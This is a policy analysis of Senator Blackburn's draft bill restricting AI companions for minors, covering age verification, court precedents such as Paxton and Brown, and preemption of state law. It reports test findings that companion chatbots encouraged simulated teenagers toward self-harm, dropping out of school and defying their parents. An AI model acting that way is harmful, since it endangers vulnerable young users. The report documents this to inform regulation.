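A ban is the only one of these measures that doesn't require identifying the dangerous features in advance, which is an advantage when researchers know so little about long-term effects. But the evidence doesn't clearly support setting the age at 18. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that adolescents under 15 are especially likely to see chatbots as friends, and in the survey of 3,466 adolescents, the younger ones more often reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Congress could ban companions for younger children and let older teenagers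 use ones that met strict rules on crises and manipulation. That would fit the current evidence better than Title V, although no study has tested what the age cutoff should be.

### Whether to wait for proof

Supporters of a ban argue that society acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Common Sense Media notes that 73% of online American teenagers used social networks by 2009, about three years after Facebook opened to the public, and that AI seems to be spreading at least as fast. SSRS's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) makes the same comparison and notes that conversations about safety are again lagging behind the technology.

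The argument has force because good studies take years. If researchers began following a group of 13-year-olds today, the participants would be nearly adults by the time the researchers learned how companions had affected them. The possible harms are also unequal, because a child's death is permanent and far worse than a teenager's loss of a harmless companion she enjoyed.

Supporters of a ban sometimes claim more than the evidence shows. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) says its research is "clear" that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18. Much of the evidence for that view comes from tests like those Common Sense Media ran with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. In those tests, companions readily supported simulated teenagers who wanted to drop out of school or ignore their parents, according to CSBA's *Social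 companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*. The results are good reasons to think these products are badly designed, but they do not show that a better-designed companion would be unsafe for a 17-year-old.

The comparison with social media also supports early action more clearly than it supports a ban. In Title IV of the same draft, Blackburn lets teenagers stay on social networks and requires the companies to change harmful features. Someone who thinks Congress should have done that in 2010 could reasonably want the same approach for AI companions now. A supporter of Title V could answer that social networks connect teenagers to real friends, so teenagers would lose more if they were banned from them. That may be true, but claims about benefits need evidence as much as claims about harms do.

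A ban would also make some of that evidence harder to collect, because researchers in the United States could no longer study minors who use companions legally. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the ban an expiry date, allowing supervised studies and requiring companies to share data with researchers.

### Findings that could change the debate

The case for the ban would be much stronger if a large study followed minors over time and found that using companions predicted worse mental health, even after accounting for earlier distress. It would be stronger still if teenagers slept better or saw more of their friends after losing access. People who favor parental controls would then have to explain why parents should be free to permit a product that harms most of the minors who use it.

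Supporters of the ban should reconsider if evidence shows that minors who use companions with good safeguards do as well as similar minors who use no companions. They should also worry if it shows that most teenagers who lose access move to less safe apps. Either finding would favor regulating companions over banning them.

Character.AI's restriction could help answer these questions. Users who were 17 in November 2025 were supposed to lose their characters, while otherwise similar users who had just turned 18 kept them. Researchers could compare the two groups' moods, sleep and use of other apps before and after the change. They would need data from before the cutoff, perhaps from surveys already following teenagers, and false ages would make the comparison less reliable. But none of these findings would resolve EFF's objection to identity checks.

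## Whether age checks work and would survive in court

Title IV of Blackburn's draft, the Kids Online Safety Act, orders a study of age verification but does not require platforms to do it, while Title V requires chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Current face-scanning software can separate most 13-year-olds from most adults, but it cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. The Supreme Court has upheld mandatory checks for pornography sites. Lower courts have split over similar laws for social media, and they do not seem to have ruled yet on mandatory checks for chatbots.

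Section 417 of the text from Senator Blackburn's office would have the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC study how a device or its operating system could verify age. They would look at accuracy, privacy, access for people with disabilities, devices people already own, and whether checks would make it harder for small companies to compete. Their report to Congress would be due a year after enactment. Under Title V, chatbot companies would freeze everyone's accounts and start age checks 180 days after enactment, about six months before the report is due.

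### Four ways to check an age

In an identity document check, the user photographs a passport or driver's license, and software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. Many services also ask for a live selfie to compare with the photograph, because otherwise a teenager could submit a parent's license. This method gives an exact age, but it reveals the most about the user and excludes people without documents.

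Face-based estimation needs only the selfie. Software trained on pictures of people of known ages estimates the user's age from how they look. It doesn't need a name, and the company can delete the picture within seconds.

A company can also infer a user's age from behavior, such as the subjects they raise or the hours they are online. OpenAI introduced such a system in ChatGPT in January 2026, and adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Most users never have to do anything, but the company has to analyze how everyone uses the product.

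The last method moves the check to the phone. Apple or Google verifies a person's age once and then tells each app the person's age range, without passing on a document. Its main weakness is shared devices, since a child using her mother's unlocked tablet looks like an adult to every app on it.

Title V clearly allows identity documents. Any other method must "reliably and accurately" determine whether a user is an adult, so face estimation would qualify only if its error rate were low enough. Inferring age from behavior alone would probably not qualify, because the company must ask the user for age data.

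An app store's signal might qualify if the store had verified the person instead of accepting a typed birth date. The Senate committee's rewritten GUARD Act expressly accepts such verified signals.

### Errors near the age of 18

NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, tests software that estimates age from faces, which companies submit voluntarily. Its 2024 study of six algorithms found that their performance varied widely, with "room for improvement across the board".

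An algorithm submitted later by the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for people aged 13 to 16, the lowest in that category in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. But it put only 57% of them in the correct age band, and it put 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in the teenage band. Biometric Update's *ROC is the top US firm for age estimation* reports that the second-best algorithm in a later ranking had an average error of 2.96 years across a broader set of photographs.

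NIST has since begun highlighting how the error changes with the number of pixels between a person's pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. This matters for chatbot age checks because many users would take the picture in a dim bedroom with a cheap phone.

An average error of three years causes many mistakes near the cutoff. Suppose a companion app has 1 million users and relies on age-estimation software with an average error of 2.96 years. If the estimates form a bell curve centered on each person's true age, the standard deviation is about 3.7 years. The table shows how many users of each age the app would admit with a minimum estimated age of 18 and with a minimum of 25.

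| True age | Users | Admitted with a cutoff of 18 | Admitted with a cutoff of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15½ | 50,000 | 12,500 | 260 |
| 17½ | 50,000 | 22,300 | 1,080 |
| 19½ | 100,000 | 65,700 | 6,900 |
| 22½ | 200,000 | 177,500 | 50,000 |
| 30½ | 600,000 | 599,800 | 558,500 |

With a cutoff of 18, the app would admit about 35,000 of its 100,000 minors and block about 57,000 of its 900,000 adults. Raising the cutoff to 25 would reduce the number of minors admitted to about 1,300 but increase the number of adults blocked to about 285,000.

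Real results would differ, because errors don't follow a perfect bell curve and the software may do better with teenagers than with older people. But more accurate software would help little with people just under the cutoff. If the average error fell to 1.88 years, a 17½-year-old would still pass a cutoff of 18 about 42% of the time, down from 45%.

The usual solution is to combine face scans with document checks. Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark* explains that NIST based its evaluation on "Challenge 25", the practice in British shops of asking anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification. NIST's early results suggested that, with suitable thresholds, a face scan could work about as well as checking the birth date on a document. Most adults over 30 would then need only a selfie, and the 285,000 the scan stopped could show a license.

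Title V makes this difficult because it requires every user to go through every method a company uses. The app could ask all 1 million users for documents, or it could use face scans alone and accept one of the two sets of errors. A blocked adult could still use ordinary chatbots, since Title V lets minors use them too.

### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had broken into an outside customer service company and might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. A few months earlier, hackers had taken about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date. Tea had collected the images to check that its users were women, and its privacy policy had promised to delete them right after the check.

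Title V's limits on collecting and keeping age data would reduce this risk if companies obeyed them. But a company may keep the data for as long as it reasonably needs to "maintain compliance", and a cautious lawyer could read that as permission to store a copy in case the US Attorney General later asked for proof. The encryption requirement covers data in transit but does not mention stored data, such as the Tea images. Title V also does not require a company to tell users about a breach, though state laws often do.

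The rules on outside firms conflict. One clause lets a chatbot company hire an outside firm to check ages, but another forbids the company from transferring age data to "any other entity". Read literally, the second clause would stop the company from forwarding a passport picture to the firm it had hired. The firm would have to collect the picture directly from the user, and Title V's data rules would probably not bind that firm, as an earlier section explained. A breach like Discord's could therefore happen at a business with no duties under Title V.

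The outside firm could reduce the risk by deleting the document at once and telling the chatbot company only that the user is over 18. Title V would allow this, and its rule on collecting only the minimum data might encourage it, but the title does not expressly require it.

### Where checks already apply

In the United Kingdom, pornography sites and services that carry content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. Daily use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around the checks by making a user appear to be in another country, roughly doubled within weeks before falling back, according to the regulator, Ofcom. Some users got past Discord's face check by showing the camera a realistic video game character.

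Australia went further, barring children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms from 10 December 2025. In January 2026 the government announced that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is evidence that a national law can make companies act quickly. The figure does not count children who opened new accounts with a false age, and some children may have held more than one of the 4.7 million accounts.

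US evidence comes mainly from state laws that require age checks for online pornography. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in states with and without such laws. After a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a site that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The study could not separate minors from adults, and many of the adults may simply have disliked showing identification.

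The shift between sites may matter more for Title V than VPN use. An American companion app that checked every user would compete with foreign apps that checked nobody, some of which might also have weaker safeguards against self-harm. A determined teenager could also download an open model and run it on a home computer, where no company can ask for an account. But a check can still be useful if it stops only some minors. A 12-year-old who sees an ad for a companion app is less likely to install a VPN than a 17-year-old who misses a character he has talked to for a year.

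### Why the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law

In the leading case on age checks, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires some commercial websites to check visitors' ages. The law applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. They must use government identification or transaction records, and can owe up to $10,000 a day if they knowingly fail to do so.

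Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with a 1968 decision that lets states keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to it. He reasoned that this power must include the ordinary ways of using it, such as asking for proof of age, which is also required for alcohol, tobacco and handgun licenses. He considered proof of age even more necessary online, because a website's operator can't see visitors the way a shop clerk can.

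Thomas continued that adults have a right to see the material, but not to see it without proving their age. He concluded that the law burdened their speech only incidentally and that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, so Texas did not have to show that it had chosen the least restrictive method. In 2004 the Court had ruled against a federal law partly because filtering software on home computers might protect children with less effect on adults. This time the Court held that such alternatives did not matter in the same way.

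Critics say the decision breaks with earlier cases. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, from the free speech group FIRE, describes "partially protected speech" as a new category. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* objects that two holdings are hard to reconcile with precedent: that adults have no right to avoid the check, and that a burden on speech can face an easier test than a ban.

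Thomas reasoned that Texas could demand proof of age because it could bar minors from the material itself. That category of material is narrow, and he noted that the law could not conceivably cover a PG-13 or R-rated film. Very little of what a chatbot writes for a 15-year-old is obscene, so to defend Title V, the government would need some other reason to keep minors away from chatbots.

### Rulings since then

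Courts have disagreed about whether states can restrict minors' access to services that carry mostly lawful speech. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld an Ohio law that requires parental consent before a child under 16 can open an account on many social platforms. Judge Eric Clay called the consent requirement a "marginal burden" (Associated Press, 2026). He thought it precisely targeted the problem of children agreeing, unsupervised, to the terms of platforms that harm them.

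The ruling helps Blackburn's side because, according to internetcases, the court upheld the law even under strict scrutiny. But it is a shaky precedent because one of the three judges dissented and another agreed only with the result, so Clay wrote the lead opinion for himself alone. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice, which had challenged the law. In October NetChoice previewed a petition to the Supreme Court, arguing that Ohio restricts access to "massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

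In June 2026, the same month as the Ohio ruling, a federal judge in Nebraska reached nearly the opposite result. He blocked the state's age verification and parental consent rules for social media but left in place a requirement to give parents a dashboard for monitoring a child's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). In late August, an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a parental consent law in Tennessee, Blackburn's state (MediaPost, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*).

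Texas has meanwhile begun to enforce age checks in app stores. Its law requires stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. An appeals court let the law operate during the litigation (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*), and the Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July 2026. The lawsuits continue in the lower courts (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*).

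An order of this kind only settles what happens while a case is pending, so it is weak evidence of how the justices would finally rule. But if the Texas law survives, an age check for chatbots would look much less unusual, because that law covers app stores, which offer Bibles, newspapers and calculators as well as companion apps.

### Checks for ordinary chatbots

Courts could treat Title V's age check for every chatbot user differently from its ban on AI companions for minors. The age check looks less likely to survive in court.

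Its defenders can argue that the burden is small, since a user proves her age at the start and can then talk to the chatbot about anything. They can also argue that a check limited to companion chatbots would miss too much, because a general assistant can play a boyfriend on request. The America First Policy Institute reads *Paxton* broadly, arguing that if the government may restrict a product in the physical world, it may also restrict the digital version, and that this principle covers far more than obscenity.

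The main argument against such rules, which NetChoice makes in its campaign against the Ohio law, is that they require people to hand over sensitive personal data to read and speak online. This objection is especially serious for chatbots, because people ask them about illnesses, debts and marriages. Someone might not ask about HIV if she first had to show her driver's license to the company that would store her question.

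Title V's structure adds to the problem. The Texas age check enforced an age limit on the material behind it. Under Title V, a company that offered only a homework chatbot would have to verify every user's age, even though minors could use the product as freely as adults. This is like requiring every bookstore to check identification at the door because a few sell pornography.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, a law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Senate committee's version of the GUARD Act requires checks only for companions, and a challenger could cite it as proof that a narrower law was available. That version would probably be easier to defend because it is narrower. Adults could still object to proving their age before using a companion, but the check would at least enforce a real age limit.

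### The ban on companions for minors

The ban's survival depends first on whether a court treats an AI companion as speech or as a product. If the court sees it as a product whose design fosters attachment, Congress has much more freedom to restrict it. For example, a city can keep a 15-year-old out of a casino even though people talk there. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that when a law mainly regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to the most lenient one.

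A ruling on social media supports this view. In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, finding that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of users' own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). An AI companion also adapts to its user, so the government could argue that it too is a mirror. The comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges existing posts, while a companion writes new sentences.

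Opponents of the ban would start with those sentences. *AI and the First Amendment*, from the University of San Francisco, lists arguments from the Garcia case against Character.AI. One is that users help create the output through their prompts, much as players shape a video game. Another is that people have a right to receive information even if its source has no right to speak. The court refused an immediate appeal on the question because it wanted more facts first, and the case settled before the question was answered.

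There is also a practical argument for protecting chatbot output. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that the government could otherwise require chatbots to recognize only two genders. FIRE similarly argues that officials may not regulate chatbot speech on the ground that they consider it harmful, just as they may not with other expression. These arguments support some protection for what chatbots write, but they don't settle whether a company may design a chatbot to make a lonely child dependent on it.

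If companions are speech, the ban is probably content-based, because it applies to simulated friendship and emotional support but not to conversations about algebra. It would then face strict scrutiny. *Paxton* would be of little help in defending it, because that case concerned a burden on adults, while Title V would bar minors from companions altogether. The closer precedent might be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that the government has no general power to shield children from ideas it considers bad for them.

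The evidence could decide such a case. In *Brown*, the Court dismissed California's research largely because it showed a correlation between games and aggression without proving that the games caused it. The research on companions has the same weakness, although the tests with simulated teenagers do show directly that companions give dangerous replies. In the Ohio case, Clay acknowledged that much of the evidence on social media was only correlational but still relied on it, together with some experiments. A judge might accept the current evidence on companions under Clay's approach, but probably not under *Brown*.

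The Ohio law also differs from Title V in letting parents consent. Clay could call the burden marginal partly because a 14-year-old with a willing parent could still open an account. Under Title V, a 17-year-old could not use a companion even if both parents and her doctor approved. A court applying strict scrutiny would ask why parental consent, or rules on how companions respond to a crisis, would not protect minors well enough. Blackburn could make the ban easier to defend by lowering the age or letting parents consent, but either change would weaken its protection for children whose parents pay little attention.

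If a court struck down only the age checks, the ban could stop working too. Section 504 requires a company to block a person if the age verification process "determines" that the person is a minor. The draft's severability clause would preserve the ban, but without that process, nothing would trigger it.

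## Whether states may go further, and the bargaining in Congress

Blackburn's draft would leave most state laws on chatbots in force, and those laws would matter more if a court struck down Title V's age checks. Although she promotes the bill as "one rulebook" for AI, its provisions on children set minimum standards that states may exceed. In June 2026 she was negotiating a different deal with the White House that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Congress had passed neither the draft nor that deal by early December. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and the GUARD Act have advanced as separate bills, but neither has become law.

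### The four clauses on state law

Federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, even if Congress writes no clause saying so. The two conflict if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose. Congress can also set its own rule for when federal law displaces state law, and Blackburn's draft has four clauses that deal with state law.

| Section | Applies to | Displaces | Preserves |
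|---|---|---|---|
| 441 | Title IV (KOSA) | State laws that conflict with the title | State laws that protect minors more |
| 505(e) | Title V (GUARD Act) | Nothing expressly | State laws at least as protective of chatbot users |
| 734 | Title VII (AI LEAD Act) | State laws that conflict with the title | All other state laws |
| 1701 | The whole draft | Nothing | Generally applicable laws, including common law |

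Section 441 is the clearest because it expressly allows states to protect minors more than KOSA does. If a state banned autoplay for everyone under 17, a video app could obey both laws by turning autoplay off for those users.

People disagree, however, about what protects a minor. When a House committee debated its own package in March, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that parental tools could endanger teenagers in abusive homes, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. He probably wouldn't agree that a state law letting parents read teenagers' messages offers greater protection. Such a law might survive anyway, since KOSA neither requires platforms to show parents those messages nor forbids it.

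Section 505(e) preserves state chatbot laws that are "at least as protective" as Title V but doesn't specify what happens to weaker ones. A company could argue that the weaker laws are preempted, but complying with Title V would usually satisfy them too, so there would be no conflict. The clause also doesn't specify whether to compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

If a state prohibited chatbot companies from collecting identity documents or face scans, it could claim to protect users' privacy better than Title V does, but companies would struggle to check ages without them. A court would probably rule that the federal age check requirement overrides the state law, because Congress is unlikely to have meant to let states block one of the title's central requirements.

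Unlike section 441, section 734 does not expressly permit stricter state laws. A developer could therefore argue that a state law upsets the balance in Title VII if it makes AI companies liable where the federal law would not.

Section 1701 answers that argument for ordinary product liability law by providing that nothing in the draft preempts a generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law or a scheme of sectoral ...". This would protect negligence claims and the consumer protection laws that Kentucky and New Mexico have used against technology companies. It would probably also protect the medical licensing rules behind Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI. A state statute written only for AI developers is not generally applicable in the usual sense, so it would have to rely on section 734.

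Courts sometimes read such clauses more narrowly than their wording suggests. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving common law claims did not save a claim that conflicted with a federal car safety standard. Section 1701 is more firmly worded, since it applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the draft.

That phrase creates a problem for section 419, which bars the use of KOSA's duty of care in state-law cases. California's Unfair Competition Law is generally applicable, so the state could argue that section 1701 overrides that bar. A platform would reply that section 419 limits the use of a federal duty and leaves the state law itself intact. Blackburn could settle the question by exempting section 419 from section 1701.

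Neither Title I nor Title III has its own clause on state law. But once Title III's repeal of Section 230 took effect, a state could try to make platforms liable for some of their users' posts, subject to the First Amendment.

### How three state measures would fare

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for customer service bots and some others. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone an operator injures by breaking the law can sue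 for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Most of SB 243 would probably survive. It is weaker than Title V in one major respect, because it lets minors use companions, but it has a crisis protocol and a private right to sue, which Title V lacks. An operator could obey both laws by keeping minors off its companions, displaying the federal notice every 30 minutes and following California's protocol for adults. If an operator had no protocol, a family in California could sue.

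California's rules for minors would matter less once federal law barred minors from companions, but they would still be useful. SB 243 defines a companion by what the chatbot is capable of, while Title V defines it by what the company designed the chatbot to do. A general assistant might therefore be a companion under California law but not under Title V. Teenagers could keep using it, and California's reminders and limits on sexual content would still apply.

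New York's legislature went further in June 2026. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported the final passage of S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and let the state's attorney general seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still needed the governor's signature when it passed.

A law on those terms would have a good chance of surviving under section 505(e) because its main rule is the same as Title V's. It would also let New York seek fines, which states cannot do under Title V. A company that let New York teenagers use a companion could owe up to $100,000 per violation to the federal government and up to $25,000 to the state.

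Ohio's parental consent law for social media would also survive. KOSA requires consent for children under 13 and Ohio requires it for children under 16, so a platform could comply with both by getting parental consent for all Ohio users under 16. But Section 441 cannot protect the law from NetChoice's First Amendment challenge.

A social network with a built-in companion would therefore have to follow Blackburn's rules and all three of these state measures. This is hard to reconcile with the goal, in the draft's formal title, of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Nothing in the draft would stop states from adding requirements, and those most active on AI are likely to keep doing so. Blackburn could answer that strong federal rules would give states less reason to write their own, since a legislature might not bother to ban companions for minors if Congress had already done so.

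### The White House position

The White House framework of March 2026 was more cautious about letting states keep their laws than Trump's December order, which spared lawful state laws on child safety. The framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but to let states enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children. It also opposed state regulation of AI development and warned Congress against open-ended liability.

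The difference between child safety laws and *generally applicable* child safety laws matters for chatbots. A state's ban on child sexual abuse material applies to everyone, including people who make such images with AI, so it would clearly remain in force. SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots, so although it is a child safety law in the order's sense, the framework's exception doesn't clearly cover it.

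Blackburn's draft would preserve both kinds of law. Its duty of care in Title I and the claims in Title VII would also create the open-ended liability that the White House warned against. Her draft and the framework differed considerably on the powers of states.

### Blackburn and the 2025 moratorium

A dispute over state AI laws in the summer of 2025 helps explain Blackburn's approach. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar restriction to federal money for broadband. Blackburn objected, partly because Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

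On 29 June 2025 Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise that reduced the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that a company could describe almost any child safety rule as an undue burden, which would have made the exemption unreliable.

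Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She said the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed federal protections such as KOSA and a privacy law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

Blackburn mainly objected to limiting states before Congress had protected the groups she cared about, three of which reappeared in the "4 Cs" of her December proposal. She would accept limits after that, which explains why she could lead the opposition to a moratorium in 2025 and then help negotiate one in 2026.

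### The three-year block proposed in June

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Stan, citing Axios, reported that Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

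A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (4 June 2026). A time limit makes preemption easier to accept, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing more. But Congress could extend the preemption, and companies would have good reason to ask for that.

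Under Blackburn's March draft, states would gain federal protections for children without giving up stricter laws of their own. Under the June package, they would have had to give up at least some AI laws in return for fewer protections. The reported terms did not include the ban on companions, the duty of care for chatbot developers, the right to sue under Title VII or the repeal of Section 230. Age verification might have brought in part of the GUARD Act, but an age check without a ban would protect few children from companions.

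Teenagers who use chatbots could have been left worse off. KOSA would probably not cover most of their chatbots, and a broad block on state laws could have suspended SB 243 and New York's ban. A 15-year-old in California would then have lost her existing protections on a companion app, even as she gained new ones on Instagram. An exemption for child safety laws would have prevented this, as long as it lacked the kind of condition that undermined the 2025 compromise.

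The timing also favored the AI companies. If the package had kept KOSA's 18-month delay and started the three-year block on state AI laws immediately, half of the block would have passed before KOSA's main duties applied. But KOSA has no expiry date, so someone who cared mostly about social media might reasonably have accepted a temporary loss of state AI laws in exchange for a permanent federal duty of care.

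By the end of June the outcome was still open. POLITICO's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported that Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that could block or replace some state AI laws. The negotiators do not appear to have published a final text. Some bills in the proposed exchange moved ahead without any block on state laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the deepfakes bill on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Another committee approved KOSA in August. Supporters have less reason to trade away state laws for bills that Congress can pass separately.

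### The House changes its position

In March, the House Energy and Commerce Committee took the opposite approach from Blackburn, voting 28 to 24 to approve a first version of the KIDS Act that would limit stronger state laws. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported that Democrats objected to that limit and to the lack of a duty of care. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York argued that the preemption would undermine state authority when no comprehensive federal standard existed.

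In late June the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and Pallone agreed on a new version that would set baseline federal standards and let states adopt stricter ones. It left out preemption of state AI laws. The House passed it on 29 June under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Within four months, the House had moved from restricting states to setting minimum standards. Over the same period, Blackburn, who had started with minimum standards, began negotiating a block on state laws.

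State attorneys general had criticized the KIDS Act in May, before the compromise, but Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told POLITICO that their warning had "weighed heavily" on her decision to vote no. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, voted for the bill as "a good first step" because its preemption was a floor that states could exceed.

This compromise did not satisfy the Senate. A week before the vote, Blumenthal called the revised House version of KOSA "dead in the Senate", as MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported. He and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, worried that two bills with the same name would help technology companies pass the weaker one. The two chambers' main disagreement over KOSA was now the duty of care, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026)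 explained.

### The Senate committees and the autumn

In the Senate, the GUARD Act advanced first, when the Judiciary Committee approved its narrower version in April. In May, Cruz promised parents campaigning for KOSA that his Commerce Committee would take up children's online safety bills (The Washington Times (2026)).

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, in the form of a substitute from Blackburn, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. A substitute replaces a bill's whole text, so some of the wording in Title IV of her March draft may no longer match the KOSA before the Senate. Dan Sullivan of Alaska withdrew an amendment on mental health advertising after committee leaders asked for a clean bill.

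The committee also approved the CHATBOT Act on parental controls, a study of AI toys, and Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit advertising to minors on chatbots and how long chatbots can store what minors tell them. The committee voted 15–13 for a fifth bill, the SCREEN Act on age checks for pornography sites, but must vote again because too few members attended in person.

*Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) quotes Blackburn as saying of KOSA, "We are going to get it signed into law." She has reason to be confident about the Senate, where the bill has 75 cosponsors and 60 votes are normally enough to end debate and force a decision. Getting it through the House is harder, since the House let the 2024 version die and has now passed a bill without the duty of care.

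According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), arguments over whether to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems dominated September in Washington, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. These disputes were mostly not about children, but they competed with KOSA and the GUARD Act for time before the November elections.

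Neither bill appears to have reached a full Senate vote by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the committees would have to start again.

### What remains of the draft

Blackburn does not appear to have introduced the draft. The Senate has been working on KOSA, the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act separately, and none of the votes described here was on the full 291-page draft. The draft now matters in practice for the combination it proposed and for the provisions other senators might reuse.

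Blackburn's election as governor of Tennessee makes it less likely that anyone will introduce the whole package, because the Senate loses the member who assembled it and has the most reason to keep its 17 titles together. KOSA is in a better position because Blumenthal has led it with her since 2022. The GUARD Act never depended on her, since its main sponsors are Hawley and Blumenthal.

Blackburn could still influence the debate as governor of Tennessee. The governor appoints replacements for vacant Senate seats, so either she or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will choose her successor, depending on when she resigns. That person might take up the draft. Blackburn would also have to carry out state laws that a federal ceiling could displace, including the ELVIS Act, and that may make her less willing to support a ceiling.

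The new Congress will face the same choice about the states. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. States were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026, six months after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

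### The case for a ceiling and the case for a floor

The practical case for a federal ceiling is that companies usually offer the same chatbot across the country. If one state requires a reminder every 30 minutes and another requires one every three hours, a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. It would be harder to comply with both states if one required companies to give parents a record of a teenager's conversations and the other required them to delete those conversations quickly. In a similar argument in the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer memory for a chatbot, for example to help with language learning, while Cantwell thought unlimited memory was dangerous for children.

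Supporters of a ceiling can also object that one large state may set policy for the rest. If a company redesigned its product nationwide to comply with California law, teenagers in Tennessee would live with rules that nobody in Tennessee had voted for.

States can act faster than Congress. SB 243 was in force before Blackburn had published any bill text. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as filling a vacuum that Congress left. A federal ceiling would remove state protections wherever the federal law was weaker, and children would have to wait for Congress to correct its mistakes.

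KOSA probably does not cover most chatbots, which shows how a federal law can miss a new technology. States have since been able to write their own chatbot laws. If federal law had barred states from setting stricter rules on any online harm to minors, the gap would have remained until Congress acted again.

The uncertainty over AI companions is another reason to let states differ. New York could ban them for minors while California relied on crisis protocols, and researchers could compare how teenagers fared. The comparison would be imperfect, since teenagers can use apps from elsewhere and the two states differ in many other ways, but it would produce evidence that a single national rule could not.

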